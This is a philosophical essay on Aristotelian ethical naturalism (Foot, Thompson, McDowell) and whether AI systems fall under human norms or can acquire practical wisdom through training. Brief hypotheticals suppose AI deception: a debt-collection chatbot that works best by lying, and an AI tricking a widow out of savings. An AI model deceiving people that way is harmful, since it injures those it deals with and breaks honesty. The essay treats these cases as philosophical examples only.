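Suppose meerkats once kept quiet when they saw a predator, until one began to call out, and calling later became part of how meerkats live. It would be strange to say that the first caller was defective but its descendants, which did the same thing, were not. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, thinks Foot's defenders can deal with such mutants by revising the natural history of the species. This is easy when a meerkat calls more loudly than the others, because it does better what meerkats already do, but harder when a vervet monkey gives the first special call for eagles, because that is a new way of staying alive. An unusual animal doesn't refute the natural history of its species, though, because a natural history is not an average of what the animals do.

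Woodcock then considers rational aliens. Foot's norms for humans don't apply to them, and it seems odd that her theory should not cover honesty or justice in creatures who may be very like us. Her defenders could reply that the same norms hold for all rational beings, but Woodcock points out that this would turn her theory into "Kantian ethics with a lofty but dispensable taxonomic backstory". He thinks they do better to say that each rational species has its own norms, and that species with similar lives will have similar norms. If the aliens' young are helpless and the adults rely on one another, the species probably needs something like kindness and fidelity.

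Similar lives are not guaranteed, however, and Woodcock accepts that some rational species might be vicious. Suppose a species could raise its young only by tormenting captives of other species. On Foot's theory, a member that did this well would be good of its kind. Humans wouldn't have to admire it or put up with it, just as farmers can think a wolf a fine hunter and still keep it away from their sheep. But they couldn't accuse it of a vice, as they could a human torturer. Anyone who is sure that the creature would be wicked, whatever its biology, has a reason to prefer Kant's theory. Foot's defenders could reply that such intuitions are weak evidence. Thompson says something similar about whether humans can wrong Martians, on the grounds that science-fiction cases are very hard to think about.

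Woodcock's most difficult case is a human being, Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*. Dolarhyde believes that he has become something greater than a man, and he values his victims no more than slugs. If human norms bind only humans, he could claim to belong to a new species whose members kill humans to receive the awe they deserve. Kant could ignore this claim, because in his view morality binds anyone who reasons about what to do. Foot's defenders want to reply that Dolarhyde obviously has a human body and human genes. Woodcock thinks they are no longer entitled to this reply, because they answered earlier objections by insisting that biology doesn't settle the norms and that humans interpret their own life form.

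This objection seems to confuse the question of which life form someone has with the question of what that life form requires. Thompson holds that in nature as we know it, an individual has a life form because earlier members of the kind produced it. Dolarhyde had human parents, so on this view he is human whatever he believes about himself. Foot's defenders can accept this and still deny that biologists could settle how humans should live. Descent may not clearly determine the life form of the first members of a new species, but Dolarhyde's case doesn't raise that difficulty. By the same reasoning, an AI couldn't become human by describing itself as one, even if it had learned everything it knew from human writing.

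### What kind of thing is an AI?

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that a being with a different nature would have a different morality. They give the example of the Olympian gods, who often behave grotesquely by human standards. They doubt that anything without a human nature could be subject to human morality or attuned to it. They recommend that people build AI systems as "intelligent tools".

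Tools are judged by a different sort of standard from living things. An oak's roots don't become better or worse when someone else buys the field, but what an artefact is for depends on what people think it is for, much as a technique, for Thompson, exists only if someone has thought of it. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to talk people into paying their debts, and it works best when it lies. A version that refused to lie would be a bad one. If the company then sold that version to a charity that wanted honest advice, its refusal would become a merit, although the program hadn't changed.

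So an AI can be good or bad of its kind without having a good of its own. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* ties this difference to how people should treat machines. Its scale of moral status has three thresholds. The lowest is having a good of one's own, and the other two are sentience and moral agency. A chatbot that is merely useful to its owner falls below all three.

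Some artificial agents might, though. The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* has a chapter on evolving artificial organisms that could respond to moral reasons. Thompson's account of life leaves room for such organisms. He examines a biology textbook's list of the signs of life, such as growth, response to stimuli and reproduction, and argues that no such list defines life. Even if every living thing in the universe contained DNA, he thinks, we would learn nothing from that about what life is. So being made of silicon doesn't rule out a machine's being alive.

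A being can have a maker and still belong to a life form. Thompson imagines a lake in South America where something exactly like a human cell appears and begins to divide, eventually producing a new species of one-celled creatures. He says it makes no difference whether evolution, an accident or God produced the first one. If God could start a life form, engineers presumably could too.

Solar-powered machines on the Moon might repair themselves and build their successors long after their designers had died. "They turn towards the sun in order to charge" could be true of them even if nobody was left to think it, and a machine that didn't turn would have something wrong with it. This also fits organizational accounts of function, since turning helps keep the machine running and the running machine keeps its motors in repair.

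Thompson wouldn't accept self-maintenance alone as enough. He thinks prefixes such as "self-" and "auto-" explain nothing about life, because they presuppose what they are supposed to explain. A bird that flies out of a stadium to look for food moves itself, unlike a bird that someone mistakes for a ball and hits with a bat, but the word "itself" only labels this difference. He also denies that a physical duplicate of a person, produced by lightning striking a swamp, would be alive. It belongs to no kind, so nothing determines whether the things at its sides are arms or damaged wings. This is hard to accept, since the duplicate would seem to breathe and bleed as we do. If he is right, a single program that kept itself running would not have a life form, while the machines on the Moon might have one because each comes from earlier machines of its kind.

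Today's language models are much closer to the chatbot than to the machines on the Moon. People choose what a model learns from, copy it and maintain the computers it runs on. Future systems may have a life form of their own, but that wouldn't bring them under human norms. They would be rational aliens like Woodcock's, and whether honesty was a virtue in them would depend on how they lived.

### Can different kinds wrong each other?

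Thompson thinks that justice has a two-sided form, like a contract. Someone who breaks a contract wrongs the other party to it, whereas someone who shoots a protected bird breaks the law but doesn't owe the bird anything under that law. If you kill a woman called Sylvia to give her organs to five patients, you do something wrong, and you also wrong Sylvia. Thompson asks what two beings must have in common for one to be able to wrong the other.

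Thompson argues that having similar ideas about justice is not enough. He imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who by coincidence have developed identical languages and laws of contract. Two traders, one from each people, meet in the mountains and go through the ritual that seals a bargain. Thompson holds that they have made no contract, because each is relying on his own people's law and no law covers them both. One could reply that they have a contract as soon as both act as if they do, but then they would have begun a practice of their own. Thompson requires that members of the group typically grasp the same relation from both sides, and that this is no accident.

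A shared custom could explain why people can wrong each other, as David Hume thought. But then killing outsiders is not unjust, and a kind-hearted imperialist might kill a few of them to bring the rest a better way of life. Thompson finds this intolerable. On the view he attributes to Aristotle and Foot, people can wrong each other even without common customs because they share the human life form. His example is Stalin, who reportedly had the blind minstrels of Ukraine shot and wronged them whatever Soviet law allowed.

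This view still leaves out the Martians. Thompson suggests that other virtues might protect them at first contact with humans, so that a human who killed a Martian might be acting cruelly without wronging it. He doesn't find this entirely satisfying. Kant's view would include the Martians, but it requires the single source of moral law that Thompson finds hard to believe in, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

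He does allow that different rational species could come to share practices that bind them both. In his version of the Roman Empire, a slave and his master can cheat each other at an ancestor of chess, and a corporation can be a party to a contract although it has no life form. An AI could perhaps join the practice of promising in the same way. It would be better placed than the Schlombard because it would have learned about promises from humans, so its idea of a promise would not match theirs by accident. But learning about promises would not be enough to bind it, since an anthropologist can learn a people's laws from them without being bound by those laws. The AI would also have to take part in the practice by making promises and letting others hold it to them.

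If the AI then broke its word, it could wrong someone under the shared practice, but it still wouldn't have the defect Foot calls injustice. Before any such practice existed, an AI that tricked a widow out of her savings would harm her without wronging her. Anyone who had sent it to do so would have wronged her. Many people will think this excuses the AI too easily, at least if it understood what it was doing.

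### Knowing norms that bind someone else

Thompson says that Martians might learn human norms by "a subtle sort of field-work". An AI might likewise know that humans ought to keep their promises, although this is not a norm for the AI. In the same way, people who can't see in the dark can still know that an owl should be able to.

The detachment affects motivation more clearly, because on Foot's theory an AI that sees no reason to keep a promise may be making no mistake. The AI might still care about people, for instance because its makers trained it to. A vet acts on what horses need without being a horse, so a being could be attuned to human norms without being subject to them, though Ober and Tasioulas doubt that it could be either. But if the AI stopped caring, Foot's theory would give no grounds for calling it irrational.

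A non-human inquirer would also have trouble knowing what human flourishing requires when humans disagree about what counts as a reason. If families in a valley avenge their dead by killing the killer's relatives, an observer has to decide whether a cousin's innocence is a reason to spare him. If Kant is right, any rational being can work this out for itself, because the same moral law binds all rational beings. If Foot and Thompson are right, a rational alien's own sense of what counts as a reason might be no help. An AI that learned to reason from human writing would have a sense of reasons closer to a human's, but it would have learned from people who defend revenge as well as people who condemn it, so it would still need a way to tell whose judgment to trust.

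## Can virtue be justified from outside a moral upbringing?

The philosopher John McDowell thinks people can tell good reasons from bad ones only by using judgment that their upbringing has trained. If he is right, nobody can check a moral outlook from outside all such upbringings, and no list of facts about human beings will give a person without virtue a reason to acquire it.

### The wolf that learns to reason

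In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Until then it has hunted with the pack because that is what wolves do. Now it can think about alternatives, such as hanging back during the hunt and still taking a share of the meat, and it asks why it should do its part. If someone replies that wolves need to hunt together, the wolf can agree and still ask why it should hunt today, since the pack will probably kill its prey without it.

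Part of the difficulty is logical. "Wolves need to hunt together" doesn't imply that this wolf needs to hunt, just as "human beings have 32 teeth" doesn't imply that a particular person has 32. Thompson's rule for defects does let us conclude that a wolf which hangs back is defective, but the wolf can accept that and still see no reason to join the hunt, as people often accept that they are bad at chess and see no reason to improve.

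McDowell also argues that an animal that can reason about what to do can step back from any natural impulse and decide whether to act on it. If a wolf gained reason but still had to follow its nature whatever it thought, this new ability would make no difference to what it did. As Settegast explains, McDowell concludes that empirical findings about human life cannot validate the virtues, because humans can always decide to live differently.

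The wolf may still have a reason to hunt. Perhaps it owes something to the other wolves, who fed it as a pup. But then its reason is that obligation, and a description of the species won't make the wolf see it as a reason.

McDowell was writing before Foot published *Natural Goodness*, and Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, argues that his objections clarify her view without refuting it. Foot thinks the standards of practical reasoning depend on the species, so she could say that a wolf that saw no reason to help with the hunt was reasoning badly for a wolf. She also thinks there is no further reason to give someone who asks why he should do what he has most reason to do. That seems right, but the wolf doubts that it has most reason to hunt. Foot can call it irrational, but she has no argument that starts from something it already accepts.

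### Second nature

Unlike the wolf, no human acquires reason suddenly and without an upbringing. Children learn to reason while adults are teaching them what to notice, enjoy and be ashamed of. This gives them habits of perception, feeling and reasoning, which McDowell, following Aristotle, calls second nature. By the time they can ask why they should keep a promise, they already see promises as reasons to act.

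McDowell develops this idea in *Mind and World* (1994). Many philosophers assume that nature contains only what the natural sciences describe, and so can't find a place in it for good and bad reasons. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* explains that McDowell calls this assumption "bald naturalism" and thinks nobody has to accept it. We can't learn from scientific laws whether a reason is good, but it is natural for humans to grow up able to respond to reasons. Schuringa (2018), in *Nature, Spirit and Second Nature*, quotes McDowell as saying that his naturalism is only a "reminder". McDowell doesn't offer it as a theory of how humans come to respond to reasons.

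Aristotle thought that studying ethics was worthwhile only for people who were already good. Brown (2024), in *The Use of Reason*, admits that this sounds outrageous, since bad people would seem to need ethics most. Aristotle's reason was that arguments appeal to reason, but people's ends come from the character they acquire in their upbringing, so an argument will not change someone who doesn't want to follow reason.

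Brown adds that acting well requires people to work out on the spot what acting well is, and that studying ethics doesn't give them this ability. He repeats a story that Anscombe told in a lecture. An old woman in Austria was hiding Jews in her attic when a young SS officer came to the door asking about them. Anscombe said that the woman must not lie and, after a long pause, that of course she mustn't tell the truth either. The woman pretended to take the officer for her sister's son, kissed him, asked after his mother and insisted that he stay for coffee and cakes. He was too embarrassed to correct her and left as soon as he could. Even the many people who think she should simply have lied can see that no rule about lying would have told her to do this.

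### Why McDowell rejects an outside view

In an earlier paper, *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that virtue is a form of perception. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings, because a kind person must also notice when the important fact is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset somebody else.

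Suppose two people are invited to a party, and both know that a friend is unhappy and would welcome company. One sees the friend's trouble as what matters and skips the party to stay with him. McDowell doesn't think she is applying a general ranking of friends above parties, because mechanically following any such ranking or code of conduct, however carefully written, would seem wrong in some cases.

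McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the worry that, without a code, there is no right answer, only a feeling that some people share. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his understanding of the instruction as well as it fits ours. We are right to be confident that ordinary pupils won't do this, but not because a rule in their heads guarantees it. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that people understand one another because they share "routes of interest and feeling" and a sense "of what is similar to what else".

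McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on shared human responses, so ethics is no worse off for depending on them. He thinks philosophers should stop trying to judge such practices from "some external standpoint". People can still argue about hard cases. A skilful description may bring someone to see a case differently, though it can't compel agreement as a proof would.

The comparison with arithmetic supports McDowell only up to a point. Almost everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1002 after 1000, but people with equally careful upbringings disagree about revenge. The lack of an outside proof may not discredit moral reasoning. However, a man who believes in avenging his brother can also say "But don't you see?", and we can't tell from McDowell's argument whether the man's upbringing taught him to recognize a real moral reason.

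### Rebuilding the boat at sea

If people can test their moral beliefs only against other beliefs from the same upbringing, they may simply confirm their prejudices. Rosalind Hursthouse accepts McDowell's starting point but tries to avoid this result with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors who can't bring their ship into dock can still replace any plank while standing on the others, and over a long voyage they might replace every one. According to Settegast, Hursthouse thinks people can revise a moral outlook the same way, and that enough small changes could produce a completely different one.

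Hursthouse takes a middle way between proving the virtues from neutral facts and merely restating what one was taught. She aims to explain why "I promised her" is a good reason, not to persuade someone like the rational wolf. She thinks people are already more certain that it is a good reason than they could be of any philosophical proof. Her four natural ends are meant to guide revisions to our ethical beliefs.

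The method can correct serious mistakes. In the valley where families avenge their dead, a man might notice that his neighbours never make anyone pay a cousin's debts, and that they think it unfair to beat a child for something his brother broke. He could then ask them why a murderer's cousin should die for a murder he didn't commit. Everything in this argument comes from the valley's own outlook, so people can sometimes correct the errors in an outlook from inside it.

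But the neighbours could also restore consistency by making cousins pay each other's debts, so they can't work out which belief to give up from consistency alone. In a valley where cousins already pay each other's debts, and parents punish children for what their brothers do, the man would have much less to argue from.

An outsider can propose a repair. A visitor who had learned the valley's customs could point out the inconsistency about debts without having grown up there, and so could an AI that had read its court records. McDowell's argument requires only that the neighbours judge the proposal using what they already understand.

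Foot's approach has also been called conservative. Hähnel (2024), in *Aristotelian Naturalism and the Imperfect Project of Normalizing Ethics*, describes it as a partly therapeutic attempt to recover what is ethically self-evident, one that "ultimately leaves things as they are". But he denies that this rules out moral progress. Hursthouse's method supports him, since the man in the valley uses what his neighbours find self-evident to criticize one of their customs.

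People can also revise the rules of a game from within. Hendley mentions an American football player who ran most of the length of the field out of bounds before making a legal tackle. The other team's fans then criticised the rule that allowed it. They could compare that rule with the other rules and with the point of the sport, as the man in the valley did with his neighbours' customs. But people can give up football, and McDowell doesn't think justice is optional in that way. Hendley argues that McDowell needs something like Foot's account of human life to explain why moral reasons are real.

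### Where human needs come in

The rational wolf looked for its reason in a general fact about wolves. Brown thinks many of Foot's readers make a similar mistake when they take her to be saying that people should reason from facts about human nature. Foot's virtuous person responds to particular facts, such as that he made a promise or that someone needs help. A father feeds his daughter because she is hungry, not because human children need food to develop. On Foot's view, facts about human need explain why her hunger is a good reason to feed her, but he doesn't have to think about them.

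This answers part of McDowell's objection, because it no longer matters that "humans need to rely on promises" would fail to move someone who didn't care. But Brown objects that if human needs determine which reasons are good, then a disposition to recognise good reasons must also be a disposition to recognise truths about human needs. He finds it incredible that virtue could be such a disposition, and he would drop Foot's idea of Aristotelian necessity.

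Brown is too quick to call this incredible, since upbringing can pass on habits that serve a need nobody has identified. People washed their hands before eating long before anyone knew about germs. Promising could have lasted for a similar reason, because people who couldn't rely on each other did badly. But the valley's custom of revenge has lasted too, so a custom's survival is weak evidence that it is a virtue.

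Hacker-Wright's *Human Nature, Personhood, and Ethical Naturalism* (2009) attributes to McDowell the view that human needs matter in someone's deliberation only once an ethical upbringing has formed that person's character. Since upbringings differ widely, people might end up with several sets of virtues, each of which looks right to those who grew up with it. Hacker-Wright responds with an account of the normal course of human life. According to Hähnel, Hacker-Wright holds that people become persons only through education. If so, every upbringing has to turn a helpless infant into someone who can reason with others, and one that usually failed to do this would be bad by any standard. Many different upbringings could still meet this requirement.

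Michael Thompson denies that Foot was looking for an outside foundation. In *The Representation of Life*, he considers the suspicion that philosophers who talk about life and species want to see human practices "from sideways on". He replies that if "life form" is a basic category of thought, and the idea of action depends on it, then people already use it whenever they think about what to do. Foot and Anscombe would only be making this explicit, and so looking "head on, not sideways on". Thompson agrees that ethics shouldn't rest on discoveries that only scientists or philosophers could make, and cites Rousseau's remark that one shouldn't have to make a man a philosopher before making him a man.

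Whether this succeeds depends on Thompson's claim about categories of thought. If it succeeds, Foot and McDowell are closer than they seem at first. According to Settegast's 2019 review of essays on Foot, Hursthouse reads *Two Sorts of Naturalism* as a friendly attempt to explain Foot's position. But on this reading, Foot has no more to offer the rational wolf than McDowell does.

### Justifying virtue and knowing what it requires

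McDowell's rational wolf knows that wolves hunt together, why they need to, and that hanging back would be a defect, but it still wants a reason to join in. So the story shows that someone can know the norms of a species and be unmoved by them, not that an outsider can't know them.

Settegast's review describes Anselm Müller's distinction between theoretical, epistemic and practical sceptics. A theoretical sceptic doubts that human need is enough to ground moral requirements. An epistemic sceptic doubts that anyone can show which requirements humans need, because human life is so complex and varied. A practical sceptic accepts that people ought to keep promises but doesn't think that accepting this commits them to keeping promises. The rational wolf is a practical sceptic about hunting, and an AI that didn't care about human beings might be one about promises.

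McDowell would resist separating the two questions so sharply for humans. On his view, a courageous person who sees that someone needs rescuing doesn't weigh the danger against the need. While the rescue is called for, the danger gives her no reason to run away. He infers that anyone who feels torn, or who fails to act, doesn't see the situation quite as she does. An observer unmoved by human needs would then understand them imperfectly.

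To identify virtue with knowledge, McDowell needs the claim that only a virtuous person can know what virtue requires. This seems too strong for observers, since an inquirer could know what courage requires without having courage. McDowell allows that a person who fails to act well may "in a way" perceive what a virtuous person would, and he says that we understand someone's actions when we "share, or at least comprehend" her sense of which facts matter. For example, a timid historian can work out that a soldier should have gone back for a wounded man, even though the historian knows he would have run away himself.

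The absence of a code is a more serious obstacle. The wolf's norm is easy to state, but if McDowell is right, no statement can fully capture what kindness requires. An outsider couldn't learn it from a manual, and would need something like the kind person's ability to pick out the fact that matters. That ability might still be teachable. By McDowell's own account, a pupil learns from a few examples and "some surrounding talk" about why each action was right, then handles new cases without help.

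### Is training an upbringing?

This is quite a good description of how companies train language models. After initial training on human writing, a model learns from examples of good answers and corrections of bad ones. Nobody gives it a complete formula for kindness, and it has to respond to requests that were not among the examples.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that such training could take a machine partway to virtue. Aristotle distinguished good habits from full virtue, which also requires practical wisdom. Hursthouse illustrates the difference with nice adolescents, who want to do the right thing but often can't tell what it is. Groff and Symons think a machine could at best reach this "nice teenager level". It wouldn't have the feelings that belong to good character in humans, but it might reliably do what a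 well-meaning person would do in familiar situations.

Groff and Symons doubt a machine could go further, because practical wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule. If you had promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then got a chance to hear a band you had wanted to see all your life, they think some people would forgive you for going. Foot's remarks about trivial promises suggest that she would too. Groff and Symons expect a machine to stick rigidly to the rule that promises must be kept. It could learn from examples of loyalty and fairness, but it would need more examples to learn which matters more in a given case, and perhaps another set after that. They also think it couldn't reflect critically on its training, so it would be a conformist.

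Their examples of AI, DeepMind's Sparrow and early ChatGPT, are now old. Sparrow followed 19 rules but couldn't resolve conflicts between them. Current models can discuss the geraniums at length and identify one consideration as weightier, although that doesn't show that they judge well.

The main argument also has a gap, because it moves from the claim that no rule captures practical wisdom to the claim that no program could have it. A trained model's code doesn't contain a rule about when to break promises, any more than a description of a person's brain cells does. McDowell allows that there may be a physiological mechanism behind what people do, and denies only that their understanding consists in grasping a formula. His argument would count against a machine that looked up moral rules, but it doesn't rule out one that learned from cases. The regress would also rule out children acquiring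 practical wisdom, since they too learn about loyalty and fairness from examples, and nobody gives them further examples for every possible conflict.

A better argument against calling training an upbringing is that a language model lacks the background a human pupil has. McDowell thinks a few examples are enough for the pupil "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". A child who learns to share her food already knows what hunger is like and wants her parents' affection, and her upbringing works on those feelings. Without this background, a model could be like the pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000. It might agree with good people in every case its trainers check and then do something they find bizarre, while treating it as more of the same. Our shared nature gives us some grounds for confidence that a human pupil won't do this, but for a model we would need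 other grounds, such as tests on unfamiliar cases or an understanding of how it reaches its answers.

However, a model trained on human writing has something to start from, because much of what Cavell lists, such as what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness, is present in how people use words. If a model absorbed this from millions of conversations, responded sensibly to criticism and handled new cases well, it would have much of what McDowell thinks an upbringing provides. It could also begin the critical reflection that Groff and Symons think it lacks by testing one part of what it had learned against another, as Hursthouse recommends.

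Training could therefore teach a model a good deal about what virtue requires, even if it is not an upbringing in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle wanted upbringing to make people enjoy acting well, and it is much less clear that training gives a model anything to enjoy. The model would also depend on its teachers, as a child does. If they all came from the valley and corrected it whenever it advised sparing the cousin, it would probably learn to recommend revenge. It would need books from somewhere else, or the valley's views about debts, to find out what was wrong with that.

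## Can someone outside a way of life understand it?

An anthropologist who grew up elsewhere and moved, with her books, to the valley where families avenge their dead would still have to learn what her new neighbours mean by honour and shame. Social scientists have argued since the nineteenth century about how an outsider can do this. She might have to join in with their way of life, or imagine joining in, or perhaps only learn how they talk.

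### Joining in, imagining and talking

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that we explain nature but understand the life of the mind. A physicist connects events through hypotheses, while a historian who reads a general's letters can follow how his fear led to his decision because she knows from her own life what fear does. Dilthey called this *Verstehen*, German for "understanding". She can't join a battle that ended centuries ago, so she has to relive it in imagination. In his later work Dilthey relied more on what people leave behind, such as laws and buildings, whose meaning is public. But he still thought that interpretation would be impossible if other people's expressions were completely alien to us.

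Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, thought imagination was helpful for understanding others but not always necessary. He liked the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. If we see a man chopping wood, we can tell at once what he is doing, but to understand why, we have to find out whether he is earning a wage or working off his anger. When an action is a sensible means to an end, we can follow it much as we follow a calculation. People who are prone to anger and envy understand them more easily, and Weber admitted that we may grasp values very far from our own only intellectually. He also insisted that a convincing interpretation remains a hypothesis until evidence supports it. An outsider with no feelings would therefore lack one good source of hypotheses, but it could still test them.

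The American linguist Kenneth Pike relied on informants instead of imagination. English speakers let out a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not after the *p* in "spin", and most of them never notice. In Hindi, the same puff can turn one word into another. A phonetic description records the puff in both languages, but a phonemic one records it only where it distinguishes words, as in Hindi. In 1954 Pike extended this contrast from sounds to behaviour in general and shortened the two words to "etic" and "emic". An etic description uses categories that an observer can apply anywhere, and an emic one uses the distinctions that matter to the people being described. A linguist finds the emic distinctions by changing one sound at a time and asking speakers whether it is still the same word. An outsider could similarly separate promises from predictions by asking people whether anyone would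 have a right to complain if what was said didn't happen.

Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that an outsider might also have to change the distinctions she makes. His example was the Azande of Central Africa. According to Wheater, the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among them on and off between 1926 and 1930. To find out whether someone had bewitched them, the Azande gave poison to a chicken and watched whether it died. When the oracle turned out to be wrong, they blamed witchcraft or a broken taboo. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's comment that an error in one mystical notion "merely proves the correctness of another". Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande's beliefs were coherent but false.

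Winch replied in 1964 that Evans-Pritchard had treated Zande magic as if it were failed science. The Azande believed that witchcraft ran in families, so a few proven cases should have implied that whole clans were witches, but they did not draw that conclusion. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes Winch as saying that a European who presses them to draw it is the one "guilty of misunderstanding". Winch suggested that the rites might be a way of recognising how much in life is beyond anyone's control, and of going on living together after a misfortune. An outsider doesn't have to practise magic to see this, but her own thinking has to allow for practices that aren't attempts at science. Evans-Pritchard did join in to some extent, running his household by the poison oracle and finding it as good a method as any, without coming to believe in witches.

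Winch denied that something is rational just because a society calls it rational. But his approach is better suited to finding the point of a practice than to criticising it. For example, an outsider who knows what the oracle means to the Azande still has to ask whether a man accused because of it has hurt anybody.

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, came closest to requiring an outsider to join in. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), he pointed out that we can't explain shame without mentioning shameful situations, or explain what makes a situation shameful without mentioning shame. An outsider therefore can't come to understand either one just by collecting neutral facts. If she can't see the sense in what people do, Taylor thought, she may have to change herself and not just look harder. He later denied that she has to end up agreeing with them. Instead, he thought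 she should look for a language that describes both their way of life and her own as possible ways of being human, and that in doing so she may find that either side has misunderstood itself.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought much less was necessary. Bronisław Malinowski had helped create the image of the fieldworker as extraordinarily empathetic, but his posthumously published diary was full of rude remarks about the people he lived with. In *From the Native's Point of View*, Geertz (1974) argued that the diary raised a question about knowledge more than about Malinowski's character. How can anthropologists know how people think and feel if they don't think and feel the same way? Geertz answered that "you don't have to be one to know one". An outsider can learn the words, images and institutions through which people present themselves to one another.

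In Java, Geertz met a young man whose wife, the centre of his life, had suddenly died. He greeted everyone with a fixed smile and apologised formally for her absence. An observer who judged by his smiles would have thought him happy. But the Javanese whom Geertz knew distinguished the inner realm of feeling from the outer realm of conduct and tried to make both smooth, so the smile was part of how the man tried to bear his grief. In Bali, Geertz decided that *lek*, usually translated as "shame", is closer to stage fright, because the Balinese think of a person mainly as someone playing a part. He reached such conclusions by moving back and forth between small details and an idea of the whole way of life, as an observer of Thompson's plankton-eating shark would have to do. He compared this kind of understanding to getting a joke.

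### Which acts are cruel?

Philosophers have a more precise argument about what an outsider can learn. It concerns thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" and "brave" do. In 1981, John McDowell used such concepts to attack non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and don't state facts. On the version he had in mind, someone who calls an act cruel has noticed some neutral feature of it and disapproves of that feature. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's argument from four premises:

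1. People genuinely apply at least some moral concepts, and don't just sound off when they use them.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any concept that people genuinely apply picks out a kind of thing that we could describe without evaluating it.
3. An outsider who ignored the point of the evaluation could, in principle, learn to recognise any kind of that sort.
4. For at least one genuine moral concept, this outsider could not learn which things it applies to.

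It follows that at least one genuine moral concept doesn't pick out a neutral kind, so non-cognitivism is false. Some non-cognitivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, avoid this conclusion by denying that a genuine concept has to pick out a neutral kind. For an outsider who wants to learn about human life, though, the important question is whether McDowell is right that the observer he describes couldn't master some moral concepts.

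He thinks so because the things people call cruel may share no pattern that is visible without the evaluation. Pulling the wings off a fly is cruel, and so is reading a child's love letter out to the class, or letting someone go on hoping for a job that has already been filled. These acts have almost nothing physical in common. Nor does the amount of pain make them cruel, since a dentist may cause more without being cruel. An outsider who had only neutral descriptions of a thousand cruel acts might be unable to tell whether a new act was cruel.

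R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, found this argument very weak. He imagined a hard-bitten man who doesn't value kindness but knows which qualities other people call kind. Hare thought that if this man met someone with qualities very like those, he could easily predict that people would call that person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a separate descriptive meaning, which is what McDowell questions. It is hard to know which qualities are "very like" each other. A dentist with a drill looks very like a torturer with a drill, and we need to know why people object to cruelty to see that the likeness doesn't matter.

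McDowell doesn't prove that cruel acts have no neutral pattern in common. Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against the idea. Väyrynen adds that many concepts unrelated to value may be in the same position. Pains, for instance, may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological words, and the same may be true of beliefs. If so, an inquirer that had learned what beliefs are would need some further reason to think it couldn't learn what cruelty is.

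The outsider in McDowell's argument is also unusually incurious. She fails because she won't even try to make sense of the community's admiration for a virtue, and few anthropologists work like this. McDowell doesn't require her to share the admiration, and says "there need be no difficulty about that".

Bernard Williams, who made the term "thick concept" familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), based his reply on this difference. He agreed that nobody could learn such a concept by treating it as just a strange way of sorting neutral facts. But he argued that a sympathetic observer can imaginatively grasp what the concept is for, and then follow the practice and anticipate how people will use the word, without sharing their values. He compared this observer to someone who knows a school's slang but isn't a pupil there, and who can report what the pupils would call something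 even though it isn't her place to call it that herself.

Suppose the people in the valley have a word that condemns a man for leaving his dead unavenged. An observer who knew that families there depend on each other's readiness to take revenge could work out that people would apply the word to a man who took money from the killers, but not to one who was waiting until his sons had grown up. She could work this out even if she thought revenge was wrong. She would then know what people there mean by the word, but not yet whether anyone deserves it.

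A language model learns from writing full of people explaining why something was cruel, so it isn't much like McDowell's outsider and may be more like Williams's observer. But if a model used "cruel" correctly in new cases, that alone wouldn't show whether it had grasped the point of the word or had found some neutral pattern too complicated for anyone to state.

### Passing for an expert

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have tested how much someone can learn about a field just by talking with the people in it. They use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in the language of a field one doesn't practise. Collins, for example, had spent decades studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics.

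Their test is a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge from some group puts written questions to two hidden people, a member of the group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. In experiments that Collins, Evans and colleagues reported in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal colour vision could not reliably identify them. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them. Judges with perfect pitch likewise caught people who lacked it. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to immersion, because colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, but few of us have spent much time listening to people talk about being colour-blind or having perfect pitch.

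Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. One asked whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles swell and shrink without changing its shape. Nine physicists in the field compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

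This evidence comes from only one pretender and a few questions, and Collins could not have built a detector. Even so, he had apparently learned to make new judgments in the field, not just repeat old ones, by talking to the people who work in it. The colour-blind pretenders are even closer to the outside observer, since they could talk convincingly about experiences they had never had.

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a related test, in which people compared a language model's moral evaluations with evaluations by humans. People rated the model's evaluations better on average, especially about acts that harmed someone, but the model failed the test because they could tell which evaluations were its own. That failure is hardly evidence of poor understanding if the quality of the model's answers helped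 people identify them. The researchers suggest that a harder version should compare models with people trained in ethics.

### Verdicts and the reasons for them

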